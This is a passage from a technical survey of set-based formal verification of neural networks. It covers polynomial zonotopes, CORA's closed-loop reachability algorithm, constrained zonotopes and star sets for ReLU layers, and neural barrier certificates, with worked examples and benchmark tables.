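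Raising the polynomial degree reduces the approximation error sooner for smooth activation functions than for ReLU. For tanh on [-1,1], a cubic fitted by regression has an error below 0.006, about a tenth of the error of the best line in the table above. For ReLU on the same interval, a cubic is no better than a quadratic, because ReLU is the sum of 0.5x and an even function.

To decide where to raise the degree, the program multiplies each neuron's current approximation error by its sensitivity, which measures how strongly a small change in the neuron's input affects the network's outputs. A large error in a neuron that hardly affects the outputs therefore counts for less than a small error in an influential one. The program computes the sensitivities by backpropagation, the method also used to compute gradients in training, and combines the effects on the different outputs into one number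 for each neuron.

Each round changes only one layer. The number of generators after a layer depends on the highest polynomial degree in that layer, so once one neuron has a cubic, the others can have cubics without adding more generators. Ladner and Althoff tried two variants. The neuron-wise variant raises the degree of every neuron in the chosen layer whose score is close enough to the highest. The layer-wise variant raises the degree of the whole layer with the largest combined score.

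They made three further changes to the basic algorithm:

- The approximation errors become dependent generators, so later polynomial maps treat them exactly. The price is a new dependent factor for each error.
- The program remembers the input bounds of each neuron from earlier rounds and uses the tightest. In the first round all approximations are linear, so for an ordinary box of inputs the quick bounds are exact for the computed set. Later rounds can fall back on them when the quick bounds of a curved set are poor.
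- Before each layer, order reduction shrinks the set so that it will have roughly a fixed number of generators afterwards. With a limit of a million, the set may have about 1,000 generators before a quadratic layer but only about 100 before a cubic one.

A higher degree does not always improve the enclosure, because it forces a coarser order reduction beforehand. Ladner and Althoff prove that the enclosure converges to the true output set as the number of rounds and the generator limit go to infinity and the sampling tolerance goes to zero. In their experiments, the degree went no higher than five, and order reduction caused some sets to explode.

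These experiments used random sigmoid networks with two inputs, two outputs and 50 neurons in each hidden layer, ten networks for each depth. Ladner and Althoff compared the area of the final output set for six ways of scoring neurons, including random scores, approximation error alone, and error times sensitivity. On the 60 networks with three to eight activation layers, error times sensitivity gave the smallest area 52 times and error alone the other eight. On the ten networks with two activation layers, error times sensitivity came first once, while random scores and error alone tied at five. Sensitivity therefore seems to matter mainly in deeper networks. The program refined mostly early layers when it used error alone, and spread the refinements more evenly when it used the product.

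The method was up to a thousand times faster on deep networks than raising every neuron's degree in each round without reusing bounds, and it gave tighter sets. The layer-wise variant usually beat the neuron-wise one. Ladner and Althoff conclude that selecting individual neurons brings no benefit in the current implementation.

The sensitivity is calculated at a single random point in the input set, which is a weakness for ReLU networks. A ReLU neuron that is inactive at that point has a sensitivity of zero, even if it is active elsewhere in the set and has a large error. Sigmoid neurons always have a positive slope, so the comparison of scores could not reveal this problem.

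The first of two tests on trained networks used a sigmoid network with six hidden layers of 200 neurons that classifies handwritten digits. Ladner and Althoff picked ten images that linear approximations could verify when every pixel value varied by up to 0.012, then increased this perturbation until linear approximations failed. Refinement still verified all ten, in 48 seconds on average. The six perturbations they list range from 0.0125 to 0.0257, so the verified perturbation barely grew for one image and more than doubled for another.

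The second test was the closed-loop quadrotor benchmark. With linear approximations, the reachable set grew uncontrollably after a few steps and CORA aborted after 15 seconds. Raising the degree in only the first activation layer was enough to verify the benchmark, in 296 seconds. POLAR, a tool based on Taylor models, took 1,533 seconds. The program selected the degrees once, from the initial set, and kept them for the whole run.

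Later steps, such as checking the set against the unsafe outputs, take more computation when the set has a higher degree. Ladner and Althoff (2024), in *Exponent Relaxation of Polynomial Zonotopes and Its Applications*, reduce this computation by merging generators with similar exponents.

### Networks whose weights are uncertain

So far the weights have been fixed numbers. In an analog neural network, an electronic circuit multiplies using currents, and small manufacturing differences change the weights from chip to chip. *Formally Verifying Analog Neural Networks Under Process Variations Using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Abu-Haeyeh, Ladner and colleagues, 2026) extends the layer-by-layer method to such circuits. Designers usually study these variations with Monte Carlo simulations of many randomly varied copies of the circuit, which can take up to a day for one input.

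The circuit's transistors have more than 50 varying parameters, but a sensitivity analysis showed that two of them, φ₁ and φ₂, explain most of the variation in a neuron's output. The circuit stores each weight in six bits, which gives 64 possible weights. For each weight, Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues fitted a cubic polynomial in φ₁ and φ₂ to simulations of a single neuron, and added a third variable, φ₃, for the remaining variation. This takes 12 minutes and works for every network built from the same neuron circuit.

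Each weight is then a polynomial in a few bounded variables, so the weight matrix is a polynomial zonotope whose entries share dependent factors. Multiplying this matrix by the input set only involves multiplying polynomials, so the result is also a polynomial zonotope. The shared factors matter because a change in φ₁ shifts all the weights on a chip together. The ReLU steps work as before.

Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues tested four small networks. They compared CORA's enclosures with 1,000 simulations for each input and then computed the verified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network provably classifies correctly for all parameter values in the allowed range. The ranges extend one, two or three standard deviations (σ) to each side of the nominal value. Times are per input, and the times and enclosed shares are for the 3σ range:

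| Network | Simulation (s) | CORA (s) | Simulations enclosed | Nominal accuracy | Verified, 1σ | Verified, 2σ | Verified, 3σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 5,480 | 9.5 | 99.1% | 98% | 96% | 95% | 27% |
| Iris flowers | 866 | 1.2 | 98.0% | 92% | 88% | 83% | 48% |
| Digits, fully connected | 29,593 | 1.8 | 97.8% | 87% | 78% | 71% | 59% |
| Digits, convolutional | 84,409 | 3.4 | 99.5% | 93% | 81% | 64% | 28% |

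CORA was far faster than the simulations, even though it ran on a home computer and they ran on a workstation. In one example from the iris data, CORA verified the classification using polynomial zonotopes, while an earlier method using ordinary zonotopes and a linear model of the weights could not.

The guarantee is weaker than for a digital network. It covers the fitted model with its parameters in a chosen range, and between 0.5% and 2.2% of the simulated outputs fell outside the enclosures. The printed model also uses the same φ₃ for every weight. If the remaining variations of different weights are independent, sharing one factor among them can make the enclosure too small, as with any identifier shared between independent quantities.

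Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues take the 2σ results to mean that about 95% of the manufactured circuits would be usable, which seems optimistic. If the two main parameters vary independently, both stay within two standard deviations in only about 91% of circuits, and the convolutional network's verified accuracy in that range is 64%, far below its nominal 93%. The sharp drops at 3σ are harder to interpret because an input counts as unverified if some circuit misclassifies it or if the enclosure is too loose to rule this out.

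## Closed-loop reachability with polynomial zonotopes in CORA

Kochdumper and colleagues designed CORA's closed-loop algorithm to preserve the relation between each state and the control input the network computes from it, so that less over-approximation error builds up over successive control cycles.

### One control cycle

At a sampling time, CORA has a polynomial zonotope that encloses all possible states x. It then does the following:

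1. It passes this set through the network layer by layer, which gives a set that encloses the control inputs u.
2. It joins the two sets into one set of pairs (x,u).
3. It moves the pairs forward to the next sampling time, using the extended system

   ẋ = f(x,u,w), u̇ = 0.

4. It drops the coordinates of u, which leaves the set of states for the next cycle.

CORA treats the control input u as an extra state with u̇ = 0, so u stays constant until the next sample and keeps its dependence on the x that produced it. If u were instead an uncertain input, like the disturbance w, it could change at any moment and take any value in its range, whatever the state. The enclosure would then include runs in which a car brakes and accelerates within one control period. Adding u as a state makes the system larger. The quadrotor benchmark has 12 states and three control inputs, so its extended system has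 15 variables.

Dropping u at the end loses nothing that the next cycle needs, because the next control input depends only on the new state.

The one-neuron loop fits this scheme if the plant is ẋ = -u and the controller samples once per second. Over one period, the extended system takes (x,u) to (x - u,u). This map is linear, so the plant adds no error, and any excess in the computed set comes from the network or from how the program joins the two sets.

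### Joining states and inputs

The Cartesian product is the standard way to combine two sets, and it pairs every element of one with every element of the other. Kochdumper and Althoff define it for polynomial zonotopes by giving all the dependent factors new identifiers, which removes any relation between the two sets. When the sets are a controller's inputs and outputs, most of these pairs are impossible.

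Kochdumper and colleagues use a different product, which relies on how the network builds its output set. In each layer, the quadratic map a₁x² + a₂x + a₃ keeps the existing generators with the same factors and exponents, and only multiplies them by 2a₁c + a₂, where c is the centre of the neuron's input set. After several layers, the first columns of the output set still match the columns of the state set, and the program can stack them:

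| | Dependent, from the state set | Dependent, new | Independent, from the state set | Independent, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rows for x | G₁ | 0 | R₁ | 0 |
| Rows for u | G₂ | H₂ | R₂ | S₂ |
| Exponents | E₁ | E₂ | | |

The centre of the joint set is the centre of the state set stacked on that of the input set. Each column of G₁ and the column of G₂ below it form a single generator, so one factor changes both x and u. In the ordinary product, G₂ and R₂ would have separate columns with zeros above them.

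In the small example, the state is x = α₁, and the closed-form quadratic gives the control input from the previous section. The two products describe the pairs as follows:

- Shared factors: x = α₁, u = 0.25α₁² + 0.5α₁ + 0.125 + 0.125β₁
- Ordinary product: x = α₁, u = 0.25α₂² + 0.5α₂ + 0.125 + 0.125β₁

The true range of the next state x - u is [-1,0]. The computed enclosure is [-1,0.25] with shared factors and [-2,1.25] with the ordinary product. The latter is slightly wider than the [-2,1] obtained by combining the exact ranges of x and u, because the enclosure of u extends down to -0.25 although the controller's output is never negative.

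Kochdumper and colleagues attribute the tightness of their reachable sets to the preserved dependence. Their experiments compare whole tools, which also differ in how they approximate the network and the plant, so the results do not show how much of the advantage comes from the product alone.

### Moving a nonlinear plant forward

For nonlinear plants, Kochdumper and colleagues use conservative polynomialization, the method for which Althoff introduced polynomial zonotopes. The program divides the control period into time steps of length r. In each step, it replaces the plant's differential equation with a polynomial and a bound on the approximation error.

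The polynomial is a Taylor expansion, usually of second order. If z is the difference between the extended state (x,u) and the expansion point, each component of z changes at the rate

żᵢ = aᵢ + Σⱼ Aᵢⱼzⱼ + ½ Σⱼ Σₖ Dᵢⱼₖzⱼzₖ + ℓᵢ.

Here a is the rate of change at the expansion point, and A and D contain the first and second derivatives of the plant's equation there. The Lagrange remainder ℓ replaces all higher terms. It contains third derivatives at an unknown point between the expansion point and the current state, so the program encloses the states in a box and bounds ℓ with interval arithmetic. Since the set moves during the step, Althoff expands around a point close to where its centre will be halfway through.

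The remainder grows with the cube of the set's size. In the unicycle benchmark, the position changes at the rate v cos θ, and the car starts at a speed v of about 1.5 with a heading θ known to within 0.005 radians. At this speed, the neglected cubic term in the heading is at most 1.5 · 0.005³/6, or about 3 × 10⁻⁸. If the uncertainty grew to 0.5 radians, the bound would be about 0.03, a million times as large.

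A quadratic differential equation generally has no closed-form solution either. Althoff therefore starts from the linear system ż = Az, which does have one, and treats the constant and quadratic terms as an input to it. The program evaluates these terms at the start of the step and holds them fixed:

z(t + r) = e^(Ar) z(t) + Γ(r) · (a + ½ D[z(t),z(t)]) + e, where Γ(r) = ∫₀ʳ e^(A(r - s)) ds.

D[z,z] is shorthand for the double sum above. The error e covers the remainder, the disturbance and the change in the quadratic terms as the state moves during the step.

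The terms before e are polynomials in z(t), so each maps a polynomial zonotope to another polynomial zonotope. The resulting sets both contain the factors of the current set, and CORA combines them by exact addition. It then uses a Minkowski sum to add a set that encloses e.

Kochdumper and Althoff illustrate the benefit with the plant ẋ = -x + x², starting from x = α₁ in [-1,1] and taking a single one-second step. Without e, the formula gives 0.368α₁ + 0.632α₁², which ranges over [-0.054,1]. An ordinary zonotope needs a separate factor for the squared term, which widens the range to [-0.368,1].

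The tighter interval is exact for this sum but does not yet enclose the reachable set. A run that starts at -1 is at about -0.225 after one second, while the sum gives 0.264. The plant is quadratic, so there is no Lagrange remainder, and the whole discrepancy of 0.49 comes from holding x² fixed while x moves. The error set has to cover this discrepancy. With a step of 0.1 seconds, the discrepancy for this run is less than 0.02 after one step. The shorter step requires ten times as many steps, but each has only about a thirtieth of the error.

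Bounding e is circular because the error depends on where the states go during the step, and the states depend on the error. The program therefore guesses a bound by slightly enlarging the one from the previous step, and uses it to compute the set of states for the whole step. It then computes the errors that can occur on this set. If they lie within the guess, it accepts the bound. Otherwise it enlarges the guess and tries again. Kochdumper and Althoff needed one to three rounds on their benchmarks. Passing this check proves the bound because a run could leave the computed set only if its error had already exceeded the guess, and the error cannot exceed the guess while the run is inside the set.

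### Between the sampling times

A system can pass through an unsafe state between two samples, so reachable sets at the sampling times alone are not enough to verify safety. In the navigation benchmark from the 2026 competition, Sasaki and colleagues require a robot to avoid an obstacle throughout a six-second run and to be in a goal region at the end. Its controller samples every 0.2 seconds. Checking the goal requires only the set at six seconds, but checking obstacle avoidance requires sets that cover all 30 control periods without gaps.

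The error check already produces such a set for each time step. It is the set at the start of the step plus a zonotope that encloses every change of state during the step. The union of these sets encloses every state the system can reach over the whole run.

The sets for whole time steps are looser than the sets at single points in time. This looseness does not accumulate directly, because each step starts from the set at the end of the previous one. A looser set for the whole step does increase the bound on e, but Althoff expects this effect to be small for short steps.

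### Where the dependence still leaks away

The program keeps α₁ from one cycle to the next, but it does not keep every relation. In the small example, the set of states after the first cycle is

x = 0.5α₁ - 0.25α₁² - 0.125 - 0.125β₁.

The quick interval bound for this set is [-1,0.5], so the closed form gives the quadratic (2/9)(x + 1)² for the second cycle, with an error between -2/9 and 0. Squaring x creates the products α₁β₁, α₁²β₁ and β₁². If the program kept these products, the state after the second cycle would lie in [-1,0.125]. However, the program replaces each one with a new factor because β₁ is an independent factor, and this widens the range to [-1,0.184].

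About a third of the excess therefore comes from the lost products, and the rest from the approximation of the neuron. The excess is still smaller than the 0.25 after the first cycle because the controller pulls positive states towards zero.

The plant causes a similar loss. To bound e, the program replaces the current set with simpler convex sets, and the Minkowski sum then treats the error as unrelated to the state, although most of it depends on the state. In the plant ẋ = -x + x², a run that starts at 0 or 1 stays there and has no error, but the program adds the same range of errors to it as to a run that starts at -1. However, a new factor in every step is correct for disturbances that can change at any time.

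Order reduction also breaks dependencies when it turns dependent generators into independent ones. Kochdumper and Althoff partly counter this by converting independent generators back into dependent ones when the independent generators account for too much of the set's size. The new dependent factors have no link to the old ones, but later steps can track them.

### Setting up and running CORA

To analyse a closed loop, a user gives CORA a plant model, a network and the controller's sampling time. The plant's time step is set separately. According to the manual by Althoff and colleagues, CORA connects the network's outputs to the first inputs of the plant and treats the remaining inputs as uncertain. If a model lists a disturbance first, CORA would therefore connect the network to the wrong input.

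CORA also requires the network's input to be the plant's state. The controller in the car-following benchmark receives the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the car in front and the relative speed. These are all constants, states or differences between states, so a linear layer added at the front of the network can compute them. The docking benchmark already includes its controller's pre- and post-processing as linear layers.

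In the 2026 competition, CORA first simulated random runs. If a run left the safe set, CORA then computed an enclosure of the states reachable from that run's initial state alone. This enclosure contains the true state, so the violation is proven if the entire enclosure lies outside the safe set at some moment. Proving a violation this way is usually much easier than proving safety, because a set that starts as a single point stays small for longer.

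If no simulated run violated the specification, CORA tried to prove it for the whole initial set, splitting the set if necessary. For CartPole, a benchmark in which a cart balances a pole, the competition report counts the specification as verified, but only for a smaller initial set. This set is 40% as wide as the original in each of the four dimensions, so the proof covers less than 3% of the original volume.

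Sasaki and colleagues describe this procedure as fully automatic for most benchmarks, but CORA's developers tuned the parameters for every benchmark to balance precision against computation time.

CORA has no built-in support for the competition's aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, which runs in discrete time and uses several controllers. Once per second, the system gives the pilot one of nine advisories, such as "do not climb". It has a separate ReLU network for each possible previous advisory. The active network scores all nine advisories, and the one with the best score is given to the pilot and determines which network is used in the next second. Different states in a single set can lead to different advisories and so to different networks, but CORA's class for neural control systems holds only one network.

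CORA uses a custom algorithm for this benchmark and runs it separately for each of the four initial climb rates. The original specification must hold for every acceleration the pilot may choose in response to an advisory. The competition allows two simpler versions for tools that cannot handle all these choices efficiently. In one, the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, and in the other, the pilot always picks the one that brings the aircraft closest to the intruder. CORA's proofs are for these two versions, so they do not cover a pilot who varies the choice from one second to the next.

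## Constrained zonotopes and star sets: linear constraints in place of curvature

A polynomial zonotope bends because it multiplies factors together. Constrained zonotopes and star sets keep every point linear in the factors and use linear constraints to limit which combinations of factor values are allowed. These sets are always convex, so they cannot follow a bend in the reachable set, but they can have flat faces in any direction. Convex sets are enough to check many specifications. For example, the safe distance in the car-following benchmark is a bound on a linear expression, so it can be checked on the convex hull of the reachable set, the smallest convex set that contains it.

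### Equations on the factors

Scott, Raimondo and colleagues (2016), in *Constrained zonotopes*, introduced these sets for state estimation, where a program predicts a set of possible states and then intersects it with the states that fit a measurement. Earlier methods based on zonotopes had to enclose this intersection loosely. A constrained zonotope consists of the points

c + Gβ, with every factor βᵢ in [-1,1] and Aβ = b.

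The columns of the matrix G are the generators. Each row of A and the matching entry of b define one linear equation that the factors must satisfy.

Their example has the centre (0,0), the generators (1.5,1), (-1.5,0.5) and (0.5,-1), and the constraint β₁ + β₂ + β₃ = -1. Without the constraint, the set is a hexagon of area 22. The constraint restricts the factors to a triangular slice of the cube of factor values. At each corner of the slice, one factor is 1 and the other two are -1. The set is therefore the triangle with corners (2.5,1.5), (-3.5,0.5) and (0.5,-2.5), which has half the hexagon's area.

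The basic operations only multiply matrices or append rows and columns. If Z is given by c, G, A and b, and W by c′, G′, A′ and b′, then:

| Operation | Centre | Generators | Equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear map MZ | Mc | MG | Aβ = b |
| Minkowski sum of Z and W | c + c′ | [G G′] | Aβ = b, A′β′ = b′ |
| Intersection of Z and W | c | [G 0] | Aβ = b, A′β′ = b′, Gβ - G′β′ = c′ - c |

All three results are exact. The last equation for the intersection, c + Gβ = c′ + G′β′, requires both sets' expressions to give the same point, which adds n equations in n dimensions.

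Scott and colleagues prove that the constrained zonotopes are exactly the bounded convex polytopes. To convert a polytope given by inequalities hᵢ·z ≤ kᵢ, they start with a box around it, which is a zonotope. On the polytope, hᵢ·z also has some lower bound σᵢ, so each inequality can become an equation with a new factor δᵢ:

hᵢ·z = ½(kᵢ + σᵢ) + ½(kᵢ - σᵢ)δᵢ.

This construction stores the original inequalities in another form, and Scott and colleagues concede that some scepticism about its value is healthy. It is still useful because the equations restrict the factors rather than the coordinates, so a linear map leaves the equations unchanged. Projecting a polytope onto fewer dimensions can take exponential time if it is stored as inequalities on the coordinates, but takes one matrix product if it is stored as a constrained zonotope.

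The drawback is that simple calculations require an optimiser. Finding how far an ordinary zonotope extends in some direction only requires adding up absolute values, but for a constrained zonotope it requires solving a linear program, which means maximising a linear expression under linear constraints. Rego, Raffo and colleagues (2019), in *Guaranteed methods based on constrained zonotopes for set-valued state estimation*, use two linear programs per dimension to find the smallest box around such a set. Checking that the set is not empty also requires solving a linear program.

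### Star sets and slack factors

A star set consists of the points

c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ, with Cα ≤ d.

A star set's coefficients α need not lie in [-1,1], and its constraints are inequalities. In 2019, Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues applied star sets to ReLU networks in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* and built them into a toolbox called NNV. A linear map multiplies c and the vectors vᵢ and leaves the inequalities unchanged. Intersecting a star with a half-space, the region on one side of a plane, adds one inequality and no new variable.

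A constrained zonotope needs a slack factor for the same cut. Suppose the factors must satisfy a·β ≤ d. Since every factor lies in [-1,1], a·β cannot be less than -s, where s is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of a. The inequality is therefore equivalent to

a·β + ½(d + s)η = ½(d - s), with η in [-1,1].

For example, the inequality β₁ ≤ 0 becomes the equation β₁ + ½η = -½, in which β₁ runs from 0 to -1 as η runs from -1 to 1. Conversely, each equation can be written as two opposite inequalities, and the range of each factor as two more.

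Bounded stars and constrained zonotopes therefore describe the same sets. A star stores fewer variables but needs explicit inequalities to bound its coefficients. This makes little difference to the solver, since many linear programming methods add slack variables themselves. Some recent work from the CORA group uses "constrained zonotope" to mean a zonotope with inequalities on its factors.

### Splitting at a ReLU, or covering it with a triangle

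*Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems Based on Constrained Zonotopes* (Zhang and Xu, 2022) adapts both of Tran and colleagues' methods for ReLU layers. Both methods compute linear layers exactly and differ only in how they handle undecided neurons, whose input can be negative or positive within the current set.

The exact method splits the set in two at each undecided neuron. It intersects the set with the half-space where the neuron's input is negative and sets that coordinate to zero, and it intersects the same set with the half-space where the input is positive and leaves the coordinate unchanged. Each intersection adds one equation and one slack factor to a constrained zonotope, or one inequality to a star set. The result is a union of convex sets, whose number can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. The method relies on ReLU being linear on each side of zero, so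 it does not work for sigmoid or tanh.

The over-approximate method keeps a single set. Suppose the neuron's input x lies in [l,u], with l below zero and u above. The convex hull of the ReLU graph on this interval is the triangle with corners (l,0), (0,0) and (u,u), which the output y fills if

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y ≤ u(x - l)/(u - l).

The triangle has half the area of the slanted band that ordinary zonotopes use. Zhang and Xu's text prints the first condition as x ≥ 0, but their algorithm enforces y ≥ 0. It writes the output as y = uη₁, with a new factor η₁, and adds one slack factor and one equation for each edge:

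- η₁ + η₂ = 1. Since η₂ is at most 1, η₁ cannot be negative, so y ≥ 0.
- y - x = (u - l)(1 - η₃). The right side is never negative, so y ≥ x.
- (u - l)η₁ - x = -u - (u - l)η₄. The right side is at most -l, which gives the upper edge after multiplying by u/(u - l).

This adds four factors and three equations per undecided neuron, which matches the paper's count of at most 4M factors and 3M equations for a network with M neurons. A star needs one new variable and three inequalities. The constrained zonotope can be reduced to three factors and two equations for the same triangle by setting y = ½u(1 + η₁). Then y cannot be negative, so the first equation and its slack factor are unnecessary.

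Tran and colleagues measured what the triangle gains on the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, whose hidden layers have 50 neurons each. They reimplemented two competing methods in their own tool, one using zonotopes and the other using the triangle without one of its two lower edges. In all 17 combinations of network and property, the property is true:

| Method | Properties proved | Time per proof attempt (seconds) |
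|---|---|---|
| Zonotopes | 5 of 17 | about 0.1 or less |
| Triangle with one lower edge | 6 of 17 | 5 to 7 |
| Stars with the full triangle | 14 of 17 | 5 to 14 |
| Stars with exact splitting | 17 of 17 | 6 to 1,481 |

The exact method ran on 90 processor cores and the others on one. Much of the extra time goes into solving linear programs, because the software must bound every neuron's input before it can draw the triangle.

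NNV still offers both methods. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) also uses a third, the relaxed star, which has a parameter for loosening the enclosure further. When the parameter is zero, the relaxed star is the same as the triangle method.

### Closing the loop

Zhang and Xu apply these sets to discrete-time systems whose next state is Mx + Nπ(x), where x is the current state, π is the network, and M and N are matrices. As in CORA's closed-loop algorithm, the factors of the state set remain the first factors of the network's output set, so the program can add the generators of Mx and Nπ(x) column by column instead of taking a Minkowski sum. Zhang and Xu prove that the result is the exact reachable set when the splitting is exact.

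Their main test is a double integrator, a model of an object whose controller sets its acceleration. It has two state variables and a three-layer ReLU controller. The initial set is [2.5,3] × [-0.25,0.25], and the horizon is five steps. They compared their methods with earlier ones that bound the network using linear or semidefinite programming, with and without splitting the initial set. The error is the excess size of the last set relative to the size of the exact one:

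| Method | Time (seconds) | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained zonotopes, exact | 1.214 | 0 |
| Constrained zonotopes, triangles | 0.320 | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 0.031 | 330 |
| Linear programming with splitting | 0.891 | 19 |
| Semidefinite programming | 56.03 | 207 |
| Semidefinite programming with splitting | 2,048.89 | 11 |

If the error is a plain ratio, a value of 0.8 means that the set is 1.8 times as large as the exact one. This excess is not negligible after five steps, but it is far smaller than for the other enclosures. For an unsafe region near the reachable sets, only the two constrained-zonotope methods could prove safety. The comparison covers one small system and omits star sets and polynomial zonotopes. Stars should behave similarly in closed loops with linear plants. According to *NNV* (2020), they can eliminate the explosive growth of excess that occurred with an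 earlier method using polyhedra.

A nonlinear plant removes much of the advantage, because it generally maps a convex polytope to a curved set. For such plants, Zhang and Xu use methods from Rego and colleagues that replace the plant with its linearisation and add a constrained zonotope enclosing the error. This error grows with the square of the set's size, whereas the error in CORA's quadratic expansion grows with the cube. Zhang and Xu tested this method for only two steps on a Duffing oscillator, which has a cubic term. Their sets contained all 1,000 simulated runs and looked tighter than those of an earlier optimisation method. They report no running times for this test.

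### When convexity costs nothing

In the one-neuron example, x lies in [-1,1] and the triangle allows every control input u with

u ≥ 0, u ≥ x and u ≤ (x + 1)/2.

The next state is x - u. Since u is at least x, the next state is at most 0. Since u is at most (x + 1)/2, the next state is at least (x - 1)/2, which is never below -1. The computed range is therefore [-1,0], which is exact. The quadratic approximations in the earlier table both give a wider range, although they follow the bend. The triangle method also stays exact in later steps, because the neuron's input is then never positive and needs no approximation. CORA's polynomial zonotope is still somewhat too large after the second cycle.

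Like every convex enclosure, however, the triangle cannot exclude u = 0.4 at x = 0, which both quadratics do.

If the specification is a bound on a linear expression, the convex hull of the true set satisfies it exactly when the true set does.

With more than one neuron, combining the neurons' triangles generally does not give the convex hull. Suppose the controller computes u = max(0,x) - max(0,-x). This equals x, so the next state x - u is always 0, and the pairs (x,u) form a straight segment, which a convex set could represent exactly. But at x = 0, each triangle allows its neuron to output anything from 0 to 0.5, independently of the other, so the computed range of the next state is [-0.5,0.5]. The closed-form quadratics give the tighter range [-0.25,0.25], because their x² terms cancel in the subtraction and only the error intervals remain.

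The points that a hull adds can also matter in later steps. Suppose that x does not change and a second state variable records the last control input. The controller outputs max(0,x) again at the next sample, so the control input never changes. But the hull contains the pair (0,0.5), so even an exact computation of the second step would include a drop in the input from 0.5 to 0. If the specification limits how fast the control input may change, the proof could fail, even though that limit is a linear inequality.

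### Carrying an unsafe output back to the inputs

Since the input and output sets share factors, a constraint on the outputs is also a constraint on the inputs. Tran and colleagues use this with exact splitting to find every input that violates the specification. When output stars overlap the unsafe region, the researchers apply the constraints of each overlap to the original input set.

Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025), in *Out of the Shadows*, use the same idea with an enclosure, to discard inputs that are already proven safe. They pass a zonotope through the network with linear relaxations, which gives the outputs

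y = c + Gβ + Eε.

The factors β are those of the input set, and the factors ε come from approximation errors. Suppose that an output is unsafe if a·y ≥ s. Whatever the errors are, the term a·Eε is at most the sum of |a·eⱼ| over the columns eⱼ of E. An unsafe input must therefore satisfy

a·Gβ ≥ s - a·c - Σⱼ |a·eⱼ|.

Inputs that violate this inequality are safe, so the program keeps only the rest and runs this smaller set through the network again. The neurons' input ranges are now narrower, which reduces the approximation errors, so the next constraint can remove more inputs.

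In the one-neuron example, the linear relaxation with x = β gives the next state

0.5β - 0.25 - 0.25ε,

which ranges over [-1,0.5]. Suppose that states of 0.2 or more are unsafe. The system is safe, but the enclosure overlaps these states. Reaching 0.2 requires 0.5β ≥ 0.2 + 0.25 - 0.25, and so x must be at least 0.4. On the remaining interval [0.4,1], the neuron's input is always positive, so its output is exactly x and the next state is exactly 0. The second pass therefore proves safety without any splitting. This works for any unsafe threshold above zero.

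CORA combines this refinement with splitting. If the enclosure of a set's outputs overlaps the unsafe region, it first looks for a counterexample. It sets each factor to whichever of -1 and 1 pushes the output furthest towards the unsafe region, and runs the corresponding input through the actual network. If the resulting output is safe, it splits the input set, refines the pieces and puts them in a queue.

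CORA drops the constraints before it stores a piece, replacing the constrained set with a box around it. It computes the box using quick bounds that need no linear programs. On 45 instances from the aircraft networks, exact bounds took an average of 823 seconds per instance, compared with 1.0 second for the quick ones, and reduced the average number of subproblems only from 277.6 to 277.0.

Koller and colleagues tested the verifier on eight benchmarks from the 2024 neural network verification competition. These are all open-loop problems. The table compares the verifier without and with refinement on five of them:

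| Benchmark | Solved (%) | Average subproblems | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (acasxu) | 99.5 → 99.5 | 1,611 → 652 | 0.7 → 0.8 |
| Sentence classification (safenlp) | 80.8 → 89.2 | 4,402 → 1,529 | 1.6 → 0.3 |
| Image classification (cora) | 40.0 → 81.1 | 3.5 → 1 | 4.9 → 0.1 |
| Image classification (metaroom) | 93.0 → 97.0 | 18.8 → 18.5 | 7.6 → 1.1 |
| Lattice networks (tllverifybench) | 100 → 100 | 118 → 111 | 18.7 → 36.1 |

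Refinement reduced the number of subproblems on all eight benchmarks, but it did not always save time, because each round takes longer. On the lattice networks, which have only two inputs, splitting was already effective and refinement roughly doubled the running time.

Most of the additional solved instances are counterexamples. On the image benchmark that happens to share CORA's name, proofs stayed at 18 while counterexamples rose from 54 to 128. The sentence benchmark gained 13 proofs and 77 counterexamples. Narrowing the inputs to those that might be unsafe evidently also makes it easier to find an unsafe one.

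CORA matched the best competition result on four of the eight benchmarks, running on a laptop less powerful than the competition's servers. The tool α-β-CROWN, which bounds each neuron with linear functions, solved at least as many instances as CORA on every benchmark.

### Training a barrier certificate with sets

The same group has since used factor constraints to prove safety without computing reachable sets. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to act as a barrier certificate, a function B of the state that is positive on all unsafe states, zero or negative on all initial states, and decreasing along every run wherever B = 0. B therefore can't become positive along a run that starts in an initial state, so the run never reaches an unsafe state. This proof holds for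 all time, whereas a reachable set covers only the time horizon for which it was computed.

Earlier tools usually train a candidate on sample points, check it with a separate verifier, and retrain it if the check fails. Kranzlmüller and colleagues instead pass whole sets through the network during training. Their loss measures how far the computed bounds are from satisfying the three conditions, with a small margin for the strict inequalities. Training stops when the loss reaches zero, because the bounds then prove that the conditions hold.

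The condition on the states where B = 0 is the hardest to check, because these states form a curved surface that moves with every training step. The program finds them by treating zero as the "unsafe" output in Koller and colleagues' refinement. For example, if the enclosure of B on some box is 0.2 + β + 0.3ε, then B can be zero only if β lies between -0.5 and 0.1, and the program discards the rest of the box. It repeats this while splitting the state space until small zonotopes cover the surface, then bounds the rate of change of B on each one.

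Kranzlmüller and colleagues tested the method on 13 systems with two to nine state variables, using ten random initialisations for each. All 130 training runs produced a valid certificate, with average times per system of 0.5 to 19 seconds. FOSSIL, a tool that alternates between training and verification, succeeded in only 70% to 90% of runs on three systems. On a linear system with eight variables, it took 47.7 seconds on average, compared with 1.0 second for the new method. FOSSIL was faster on four systems, including one with an exponential term, where it took 0.1 seconds and the new method took 19 seconds.

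The perfect success rate depends on choosing a suitable network for each system. When Kranzlmüller and colleagues varied the network and the splitting settings for the system with the exponential term, the success rate ranged from 0% to 90%. In all of these tests, the neural network is the certificate, not the controller, so the results do not show how well the method would handle a neural controller.

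## Sets that combine polynomials with constraints or binary choices

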